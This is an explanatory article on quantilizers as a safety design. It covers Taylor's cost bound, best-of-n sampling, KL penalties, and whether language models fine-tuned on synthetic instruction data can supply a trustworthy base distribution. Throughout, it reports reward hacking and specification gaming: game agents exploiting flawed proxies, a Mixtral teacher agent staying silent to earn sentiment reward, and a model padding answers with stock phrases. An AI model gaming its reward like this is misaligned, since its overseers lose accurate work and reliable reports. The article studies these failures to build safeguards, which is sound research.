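# Quantilizers whose base distribution is learned from synthetic and distilled instruction data

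## Quantilizers and the data that fine-tune language models

A quantilizer is a type of artificial agent that picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the design in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The options come from a source of behaviour called the base distribution, and the design protects people only to the extent that this source can be trusted. Taylor suggested using human behaviour as the source. Language models have since made it easy to sample humanlike behaviour in bulk, but many of them learned to answer requests by training on text that other models wrote, so the original reason for trusting the source may no longer hold.

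### The trouble with maximizing a score

People who build an agent usually give it a score to raise, such as points in a game, money earned or a judge's rating. This score, called the proxy utility, captures only part of what they want. A maximizer looks for the action that scores highest, which may well be one that doesn't serve their real aim. Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether its trades cause a crash. The crash is a hidden cost, meaning a harm that the proxy utility does not measure.

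Real systems have done this on a small scale. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a learning agent in the boat-racing game Coastrunners that circled endlessly to hit the same boost and never finished the race. When researchers evolved simulated creatures for walking speed, the creatures grew large legs and fell over. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system gets a high proxy score without doing the intended task.

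A numerical example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the flaw is easy to miss. A text generator answers a prompt with response A or B 49% of the time each, and with response C 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy looks sound on ordinary samples because it correctly ranks A above B and C rarely appears, but a maximizer always returns C because C has the highest proxy score.

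### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer first fixes a base distribution, which gives every available action a probability. The agent then ranks the actions by expected proxy utility. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. Finally, it draws one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. An action a with base probability P(a) ends up with probability P(a)/q if it lies inside the top fraction and 0 if it lies below, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

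The "top 10%" is thus a tenth of the probability, however many actions that includes. A thousand bizarre schemes with a combined probability of one in a million make up very little of it, however well they score. At q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer, but it can still take only actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

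For the three responses above, an agent with q = 0.5 keeps all of C (2 percentage points of probability) and 48 of A's 49 points, then doubles both, so C's probability rises to 4%. With q = 0.1, it keeps all of C and 8 points of A, then multiplies both by ten, so C's probability rises to 20%.

| Way of choosing | A | B | C | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
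| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Best of 10 samples | 81.6% | 0.1% | 18.3% | 0.81 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild selection does better here than either extreme. But the designer cannot determine the right q from the proxy's scores, because it depends on how much of the top slice is bad, which the scores don't show. The designer does know that no action's probability can rise by a factor of more than 1/q. At q = 0.1, the probability of C rises tenfold. Taylor's cost bound relies on this limit to show that a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution.

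Satisficing is an older idea in which an agent accepts any plan that clears a threshold. Taylor and colleagues point out that if such an agent is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which also clears the threshold. A satisficer might also build a maximizer and hand the job to it. A quantilizer mostly avoids such plans if they are rare in its base distribution, so the protection again comes from that distribution.

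Nobody can list and rank every action open to a realistic agent. The usual shortcut is best-of-n sampling, which draws n samples from the base distribution, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when no two outputs tie, best-of-n sampling returns a given output with probability exactly Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than that output and G is the share that scores lower. For C and n = 10, this probability is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, close to the 20% from a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

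Best-of-n sampling only approximates a quantilizer. When there are many possible outputs and each is improbable, best-of-10 returns something from outside the top tenth about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Within the top tenth, it favours the highest scores, whereas a quantilizer does not. Best-of-n does share the quantilizer's cap on how much more probable an output can become. An output must be among the n draws to be selected, so its probability can grow at most n-fold, and the formulas in Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) give the same limit. It also shares the quantilizer's weakness when the score is accurate only on a model's typical samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes best-of-n as open to reward hacking in this case, since a large n makes it more likely to select untypical samples. Developers can also train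 the selection into the model, and *BOND* (2024) presents a method for doing this, so that a single draw from the trained model resembles the best of n draws from the original.

### How a language model comes to supply the options

The online forum entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. The hard part used to be finding a base distribution, and language models partly solve this problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) explains that a language model assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses, and that anyone with access can sample from it as often as they like. The distribution depends on the model's training, which has several stages.

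In pretraining, a network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The result, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses, continues text and does not answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then wanders off into an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. (Engineers often call a pretrained model a "base model", which has nothing to do with the base distribution of a quantilizer.)

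In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect instruction data, which consists of pairs of requests and good responses, and adjust the network to make those responses more probable. They maximize the sum, over all pairs, of log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after request x. This trains the model to imitate the responses, and the formula is the same whether a person or another model wrote y.

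The last stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the language model's reward. With verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training.

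A reward model is a proxy utility. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a pattern that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found: as optimization pressure grows, the learned reward can keep climbing while people's actual preference for the outputs levels off or declines. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from a reference model, often the model after supervised fine-tuning. The objective becomes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

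### Density ratio and KL divergence

Both quantities compare two distributions, but they can give very different results. The earlier example can be reduced to two outcomes, the bad response C and everything else. The base distribution gives them probabilities of 2% and 98%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives them 20% and 80%. The density ratio of an outcome is its new probability divided by its old one, which is 0.20/0.02 = 10 for C and 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 for everything else. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, it is 0.2 × ln 10 + 0.8 × ln 0.82, or about 0.30.

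Now suppose C had started at 0.02% and training had raised it to 2%. The density ratio of C is 100, ten times as large as before. The KL divergence is only 0.07, about a quarter of its earlier value, because the average gives little weight to an outcome that is still rare. If all the hidden cost is in C, the expected hidden cost has grown a hundredfold, even though the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far a model has moved, is small. The worst-case cost depends on the largest density ratio over all outputs, which can be large even when the KL divergence is small.

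Much of the literature gave the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 for n = 10. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the two-outcome example, the true value for best-of-10 is 0.26.

The choice of penalty also determines the kind of agent produced. According to the forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the logarithm of the largest density ratio is a quantilizer. With a KL penalty, the best solution instead multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the total to 1, with no fixed limit of 1/q on the density ratio. On the three responses above, β = 0.01 gives C a probability of 23%, and halving β to 0.005 raises it to 69%. Training with a KL penalty is therefore related to quantilization, but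 anyone who wants Taylor's guarantee from it has to establish the maximum density ratio separately.

### Whose behaviour the options imitate

Taylor suggested weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it. MIRI describes the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the intuition for trusting such a source. A teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. A share trader, for example, would not think to list "do not crash the market" among the instructions, but also hardly ever crashes it.

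It is hard to find a distribution that is both safe enough and useful, and Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem with quantilizers. A random draw from the top 1% of the distribution must be likely to solve the task, while a random draw from the whole distribution must still be safe.

Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations: 901 hand-played runs of a task in which a car must get out of a valley, 3,835 runs of a hopping robot played by Carey and a student volunteer, and 380 recorded games of Atari pinball. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the runs with the highest proxy scores. In all three tasks, a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy gamed it, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. Compared with imitating all the runs, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better on the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other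 two tasks. On those two tasks, the advantage over the reinforcement learner therefore came from copying people, and selecting high-scoring runs added nothing.

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) extends the idea of a human base distribution to language models. Jermyn considers training a model on text that people wrote, prompting it to describe how a good person would do the task, sampling many times and keeping the best answer. He is doubtful about the result, because the model may imitate someone who only believes they are good, and because stronger selection favors rarer outputs, which are more likely to be something no human would have written, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

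Fine-tuning on instruction data weakens that link. *Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human labelers supplied the supervision in the original instruction-tuning recipe, that they were not representative, and that the data was almost entirely in English. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) says the examples can come from human annotation or from synthetic generation, in which a model writes them.

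There is a good reason to prefer demonstrations from another model to human ones. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a person and a machine that can both solve Sudoku, but the machine cannot do it the human way. A model trained to imitate the person will rarely complete a puzzle, and neither will a quantilizer built on it unless q is tiny. If the demonstrations came from another model that solves puzzles reliably, the quantilizer could solve them with a large q.

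But supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whatever wrote the responses. If the writer was a model that reinforcement learning had already pushed towards a reward, the new model learns how likely that earlier model was to act in a given way, with any reward hacking it had picked up included as ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer that samples from the new model still multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 1/q, but that cost now comes from a machine's behaviour, whereas Carey's point about teachers and their frequent mistakes was about people. Synthetic instruction data therefore raises the question of whether some other argument or measurement can show that this cost is low.

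## What the cost bound proves and what it assumes

The cost bound holds because a quantilizer can raise an action's probability by at most a fixed factor and hidden costs are never negative. The proof takes a few lines and works for any base distribution, however it was produced. To apply the bound to a real system, the designer also has to know the base distribution's expected cost and sample from that same distribution.

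### The proof

Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer gives it, and c(a) its hidden cost. By construction, Q(a) is P(a)/q for actions inside the top fraction and 0 for those below. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remainder, (q − s)/q, where s is the combined base probability of the actions above it. Its own base probability is at least q − s, so its share cannot exceed P(a)/q either. For every action, then,

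Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Now multiply both sides by c(a). Because c(a) is zero or positive, the inequality keeps its direction. Adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's.

Suppose the base distribution assigns equal probability to 1,000 actions. One action has a hidden cost of 100 and the highest proxy score, and the others have no hidden cost. The base distribution's expected cost is 100/1,000 = 0.1.

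| Way of choosing | Chance of the harmful action | Expected hidden cost | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Best of 10 samples | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1 |
| Best of 1,000 samples | 63% | 63 | 100 |

The quantilizers reach the cost bound exactly, so nobody could prove a smaller one without further information. Best-of-n sampling stays slightly below its bound of n times the base cost. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. Here the chance is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

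The actual cost is often far below the bound. If the proxy ranked the harmful action 500th, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would never take it. If all 1,000 actions cost 0.1 each, the base distribution would again have an expected cost of 0.1, and so would every quantilizer, whatever its q. The bound must cover the case where the proxy ranks the worst action first, because the designer can't rule that out.

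No step of the proof depends on where P came from. It could describe a careful accountant, a language model or a pair of dice. What the proof does need, if the result is to reassure anyone, is four premises:

- Hidden cost is never negative, or at least hidden benefits have a known limit.
- The base distribution's expected hidden cost is small.
- The quantilizer samples from the distribution whose cost people judged to be small.
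- The quantilizer makes a single decision, or ranks complete plans for a series of decisions.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, no other rule can guarantee higher expected true utility than the best quantilizer. True utility is proxy utility minus hidden cost, so a quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q.

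Suppose a rule makes some action r times as likely as the base distribution does. The designer cannot exclude the possibility that all the hidden cost is on that action, in which case the rule's expected cost is rk, where k is the base distribution's expected cost. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q in every case, the rule must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the most proxy utility under that restriction because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the restriction allows, then the next, and so on until all the probability is assigned.

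The same problem can be written as a two-player game. The designer picks a distribution over actions, and an opponent then picks any non-negative cost function whose average under the base distribution is at most k. The designer tries to maximize expected proxy utility minus expected cost, and the opponent tries to minimize it. The opponent's best reply is to put all the cost on the action with the largest density ratio. The designer therefore maximizes expected proxy utility minus k times the largest density ratio, and a quantilizer with a suitable q solves that problem.

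The best q rises with k, so a designer who underestimates the base cost k will choose too small a q. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 across the base distribution. The top fraction q then has an average score of 10 − 5q, and the guarantee is 10 − 5q − k/q. With k = 0.1, plain imitation of the base distribution (q = 1) guarantees 4.9, q = 0.1 guarantees 8.5, and q = 0.01 guarantees slightly less than zero. The best guarantee is about 8.6, at q ≈ 0.14. If k is 1 instead, q = 0.1 guarantees only −0.5, and the best guarantee is about 5.5, at q ≈ 0.45. Once k reaches 5, no quantilizer has a better guarantee than imitation.

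Carey points out that hidden cost can be unlimited for many methods that mix imitation with optimization. These methods score each action on both proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations, then take the single best action. When the actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, so a rule that picks just one has an infinite density ratio and no limit on its hidden cost. Including resemblance in the score does not help, because the rule still puts all its probability on one action.

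"Optimal" here refers only to the guarantee. A designer who knows more about the costs can do better. In the example with 1,000 actions, a designer who distrusted the highest scores could drop the top-ranked action before sampling, and the hidden cost would fall to zero.

### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

The proof multiplies an inequality by c(a), which is valid only if c(a) is not negative. But a proxy utility can also overlook good effects, which count as negative hidden costs. Suppose one base action in 1,000 has a hidden cost of 100 and another one in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden cost is then zero, so the formula would put the quantilizer's cost at no more than zero for every q. But if the harmful action ranks in the top tenth and the beneficial one does not, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected hidden cost of 1, which violates the bound.

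Carey works out what a designer can still guarantee in such cases. In what he calls a robust reward problem, the agent's performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which nobody wrote down. A hidden cost is a negative implicit reward. The agent also has a distribution of human demonstrations, which Carey calls k-adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k, meaning that the demonstrators mostly got right what the designer left out. He looks for the best worst-case performance over all implicit rewards that meet this condition. The answer depends on how high or low the implicit reward of a single action can be.

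| Possible hidden effects of an action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm, but a benefit of at most B | Quantilizer | Its average explicit reward − k/q − B(1 − q)/q |
| Any benefit, but a harm of at most H | Maximizing or imitating, whichever guarantees more | Highest explicit reward − H, or the demonstrations' average explicit reward − k |
| Any harm and any benefit | Imitating | The demonstrations' average explicit reward − k |

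When B = 0, the first row is Taylor's result, but even a modest B weakens it greatly. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the largest possible hidden cost is 1 if actions have no hidden benefits, but 10 if an action can have a hidden benefit of up to 1. In the worst case, nearly all the demonstrated actions have that benefit, which offsets a much larger harm from the few that remain. The quantilizer then chooses those harmful actions more often than the demonstrators did.

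In the second row, the worst case for a quantilizer is that all the hidden benefits lie among the low-scoring actions it never takes, while every action it does take carries the full harm H. A maximizer also loses at most H but gets a higher explicit reward, so its guarantee is better. When neither harms nor benefits are limited, any departure from the demonstrations risks unlimited loss. The agent must take some action more often than the demonstrators and another less often, and the first could be arbitrarily harmful and the second arbitrarily beneficial.

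A designer could restore the premise by counting only harms. In the example above, the base distribution's cost is then 0.1 and the limit at q = 0.1 is 1, which is correct. But benefits no longer offset harms, so the base distribution's cost may be high. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly where the usual actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer may keep the harms of such actions without the benefits that made up for them.

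### When the base distribution is itself costly

If the base distribution's expected cost is large, the bound still holds but rules out little. For example, if the base distribution causes some harm with probability p, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most p/q. With p = 0.1% and q = 10%, that limit is 1%, but with p = 2% and q = 1% it is 200%, which rules out nothing. The bound is useful only when the fraction q is well above p.

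*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a related guarantee for an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and in a corrupt state the agent may observe a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then moves to a random state among those with observed rewards above a threshold and stays there. If high-reward states are common enough and a share x of all states is corrupt, a suitable threshold limits the agent's average loss relative to the best possible policy to at most 1 − (1 − √x)². This bound is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are. Even in the 0.1% case, an agent that settles on the highest observed reward can have a loss close to 1. If every state above the threshold could be corrupt, the guarantee no longer holds.

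The paper also gives an example in which the risk of corruption depends on whether the base distribution is over states or actions. One action leads to a good state with a reward just under 1. All the other actions lead to a single corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. An agent that picks at random between the two states ends up in the good one half the time. Agents that randomize their choice of action nearly always reach the corrupt state, because all but one of the actions lead there. A quantilizer that sampled uniformly from actions would do no better. With 100 actions, 99% of its base probability leads to the corrupt state, and so does every action in its top tenth by observed reward. The proof covers both base distributions, but corruption is nearly certain with the one over actions.

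*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the favourable case to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, from which a random pick is very likely safe. It then raises the practical problems of where to get a trusted distribution and how to estimate its expected error. Lowering q seems to improve performance but raises the risk until the agent fails, possibly without warning. In the example with 1,000 actions, lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the chance of harm from 10% to 100%, while the proxy scores only go up.

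The base distribution's expected cost cannot be derived from the theorem or the proxy's scores. In the argument, Taylor's choice of human behaviour as the base serves only to make a low expected cost plausible.

### When the model differs from the behaviour it learned

Designers seldom have the trusted distribution. They have a model trained on samples from it, and a quantilizer built on that model multiplies the model's expected cost rather than that of the people who supplied the samples. Suppose people never take the action that costs 100, but a model trained on their behaviour takes it once in 1,000 times. The people's expected cost is zero, so a designer who relies on their record would conclude that no quantilizer could do harm. But the model's expected cost is 0.1, and if the action ranks first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of 1. The theorem still holds for the model,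 but the designer has applied it using the people's expected cost instead of the model's.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this gap for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They show that an agent can be close to an imitator without being close to the person the imitator was trained to copy. In their example, the imitator has a tiny probability of taking an action that the trusted person never takes. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, and the person's KL divergence from the imitator is tiny. Yet the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes that action. The direction of the comparison matters because training penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for allowing a little of what they never do.

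Their main theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes the demonstrator, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximizes reward from then on. Both programs fit the data equally well until the event occurs, so if the second needs Δ more bits, its weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. When the event occurs, the learner gives a reward-maximizing plan a probability of at least roughly 2^(−Δ), however safe the demonstrator was.

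Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent under a KL penalty can switch to near-maximal reward at a KL cost that does not depend on the amount of training data. More data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, which happens extraordinarily slowly. A similar problem for quantilizers can be inferred from the same calculation. If Δ were 20 bits, the maximizing plan would have a share of about one in a million. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce that plan, but a quantilizer with q of one in a million could produce it almost every time.

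They also ran an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model plays a student in a written conversation, and an agent that starts from the same model plays the teacher. The agent earns a reward when a separate program rates the student's replies as positive in tone. A cap on the total KL divergence over each conversation keeps the agent near the original model. With a cap of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the program rated each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little more.

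With a cap of 10, the agent moved towards the same behaviour but produced it less reliably. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, Cohen and colleagues reason that if the agent were as close to real conversations as it is to the original model, around one in 22,000 real conversations would have to include a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, which they find implausible. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher over the cap-10 agent 85% of the time and over the cap-20 agent 89% of the time. The experiment shows that optimization can find behaviour that a model permits but that the people behind its data would hardly ever show. It used neither a quantilizer nor an ideal learner, and it did not test the claim that high-reward plans are usually simple.

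Carey's game experiments have a similar gap between the theory and the trained network. Each game had a true objective and a flawed proxy:

- In Mountain Car the aim is to reach the finish quickly, and the proxy is how far to the right the car is. The reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper the aim is to stay upright and move forward, and the proxy is how far the robot leans forward at the ankle. The reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over.
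- In Video Pinball the aim is a high score without a known trick, and the proxy is the score alone. The reinforcement learner used the trick, which is to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely.

Only pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because the trick in that game can only lower the true score. In the other two games, the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, and only plain imitation has a guarantee. Yet one of those two, Hopper, was the only game in which a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation.

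Carey names two sources of error that the theorems do not account for. The quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution, and the networks only approximated the behaviour they copied. The first could be serious, because the top 1% amounts to only about 38 of the human runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball. In pinball, stricter selection did not clearly raise the proxy score. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to learn a quantilizer from a few demonstrations than of whether the bound holds.

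Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator to close the gap. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of those hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does.

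Cohen and colleagues use this property for KL penalties, but it also restores the cost bound. If Q(a), M(a) and T(a) are the probabilities that the quantilizer, the imitator and the demonstrator give to action a, then Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ T(a)/q, so the quantilizer's cost is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's. This requires the imitator to put at least q of its total probability on acting. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such an imitator.

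### When there are many decisions

The factor 1/q applies to one draw. If an agent quantilizes each decision in a series separately, the probability of a whole sequence can grow by a factor of 1/q at every step. Suppose a trading program chooses 20 times between buying and selling, with a coin toss as its base distribution and a proxy that slightly favours selling. With q = 0.5, it sells every time. Each sale is only twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the probability of 20 sales in a row rises from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1. If the market crashes only after 20 sales in a row, the expected hidden cost grows about a millionfold, whereas the single-draw bound for q = 0.5 would allow it at most to double.

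Ranking complete plans avoids this. A quantilizer that considers all sequences of 20 trades and draws from the best half can at most double the probability of any sequence. The theorem also covers the corrupt-reward agent described earlier, because that agent makes one random choice of state and then stays there. A quantilizer that chooses step by step gets the same protection only if it selects very weakly at each step. To hold the total factor to 10 over 20 decisions, it would have to draw each decision from the best 89% of the base distribution (0.1 to the power 1/20).

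If the costs of separate decisions add up and earlier choices do not affect later situations, the expected cost of each decision is at most 1/q times its base cost, and the same bound holds for the total. If choices do affect later situations, the original proof still works with situations in place of actions, provided that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties attached to situations and the agent visits no situation more than 1/q times as often as the base behaviour does. Linear programming can efficiently find the best policy that meets this limit for a small task whose rules the designer knows completely, but an open-ended task has no such list of situations.

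*Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer that can build or modify other agents has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. An action's cost in the bound includes whatever the successors it creates do, so the bound protects people only if actions drawn from the base distribution rarely create dangerous successors.

Language models make a long series of choices even in a single answer, and the density ratios of those choices multiply. Quantilizing each token of a 500-token response, even as mildly as q = 0.9, could raise the density ratio of the whole response to (1/0.9)⁵⁰⁰, more than 10²². Best-of-n sampling over complete responses limits the ratio to n for each response. But an AI agent that works through a task in 20 responses, each the best of 10, can still make a particular course of action up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

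## Instruction data a model writes for itself

The cost bound holds for any base distribution, so a designer who samples from a fine-tuned model needs to know whose behaviour the fine-tuning data records. Synthetic data is data that a model wrote at least in part. That model may have been a pretrained one that only predicts text, or one already optimized for a reward. Developers also differ in their curation, meaning which generated responses they keep. Which model wrote the responses determines the hidden cost the data starts with, and curation can multiply it.

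### A text predictor as the writer

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, taught GPT-3 to follow instructions using examples that GPT-3 had written. Human-written examples were expensive, and people tended to write the same popular kinds of task. The writer was the original "davinci" version of GPT-3, which had been through pretraining and nothing else. The procedure has five steps:

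1. Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example.
2. They prompted GPT-3 with eight instructions at a time, six from people and two from its own earlier output, and it continued with new ones.
3. GPT-3 then wrote an input, where the task needed one, and a response. For classification tasks it wrote the label first and a matching input second, because the opposite order favoured one label. For a grammar-checking task, for example, it usually wrote a correct sentence.
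4. A program dropped new instructions that shared too many word sequences with existing ones (a ROUGE-L score of 0.7 or more). It also dropped duplicates, instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and instructions of unsuitable length.
5. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on what remained.

This produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, with responses averaging 19 words. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the response was correct and acceptable in only 58%, and every part was valid in 54%.

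Fine-tuning on the noisy data still raised GPT-3's average score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An OpenAI model fine-tuned on human demonstrations scored 40.8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. Wang and colleagues suggest that even wrong examples helped because most had the right format or were partly correct.

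None of the filters in step 4 tests whether a response is right or whether people would like it. GPT-3, which wrote the data, had not been trained on a reward either, so no optimized model helped produce the data. Any trickery in it would have to come from GPT-3's predictions of ordinary text. Ordinary errors, however, are common. If each unacceptable response counted as a harm of 1 that the proxy utility missed, the data would have an expected harm of 0.42. For a model that reproduced the data exactly, the bound on expected harm at q = 0.1 would then be 4.2, which is uninformative because expected harm can't exceed 1.

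Wang and colleagues also had text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, write new responses to all the same requests. GPT-3 fine-tuned on these responses, and so imitating an optimized model, did 10% better in human ratings than GPT-3 fine-tuned on the original ones.

A dataset's method doesn't show which model wrote it. Unnatural Instructions came from a procedure similar to Self-Instruct, but an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 did the writing. Alpaca used the Self-Instruct procedure with text-davinci-003. Even knowing that the writer was only pretrained is less reassuring than it was for GPT-3, which dates from 2020. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) lists several projects that have since added model-written text to pretraining, so a newer text predictor may already imitate an optimized model.

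### Drafts that the same model revises

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an attempt to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The guidance on harm was a list of 16 written principles, the "constitution", with a few worked examples. The model that wrote the first drafts had already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward for helpfulness alone, so it was not a plain text predictor.

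The procedure starts with requests meant to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and 140,335 by a pretrained model that was shown examples. The helpful model answers each request. For example, when a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The same model is then prompted to point out what is harmful in its answer, based on a principle drawn at random, and prompted again to rewrite the answer. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer advises against the break-in because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. These two steps are repeated, with a new principle drawn each time, until there are four revisions.

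Bai and colleagues used the revisions from all four steps, about 731,000 in total (182,831 × 4). To keep the new model useful, they added about 271,000 unrevised answers from the helpful model, two for each of 135,296 ordinary requests that people had written. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on both sets. Every response in these sets came from a model that had been trained with a reward, although the pretrained model had not.

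Bai and colleagues tracked the first writer during training with a scoring model. It predicted, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful people would find the writer's answers to 64 selected requests. Predicted harm rose as training continued. The reward measured only helpfulness, so harm was a hidden cost, and optimization increased it.

The revisions removed much of that harm. Crowdworkers judged the student more harmless than the helpful model, but less harmless than a model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harm. They judged it less helpful than either of those models, but more helpful and more harmless than the pretrained model. The full set of tests covered 24 versions of the models, with 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness.

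A reward model trained on human judgements gave each successive revision a higher harmlessness score, while the helpfulness score fell. Bai and colleagues advise caution about the high scores because such models are less accurate in that range. After reading samples, they concluded that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones made only small improvements. The critiques were often wrong or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

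The principles all concern harmlessness, so the revisions might well have left in place any other fault the helpfulness reward had encouraged, such as telling people what they want to hear. The 271,000 unrevised answers would have carried any such fault directly into the student's data. Bai and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

A new fault appeared after the next stage, which trained the student by reinforcement learning on a model's judgements of harm. When that training went on too long, the student added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative requests. In training data taken from that student, such phrases would look like a normal part of an answer.

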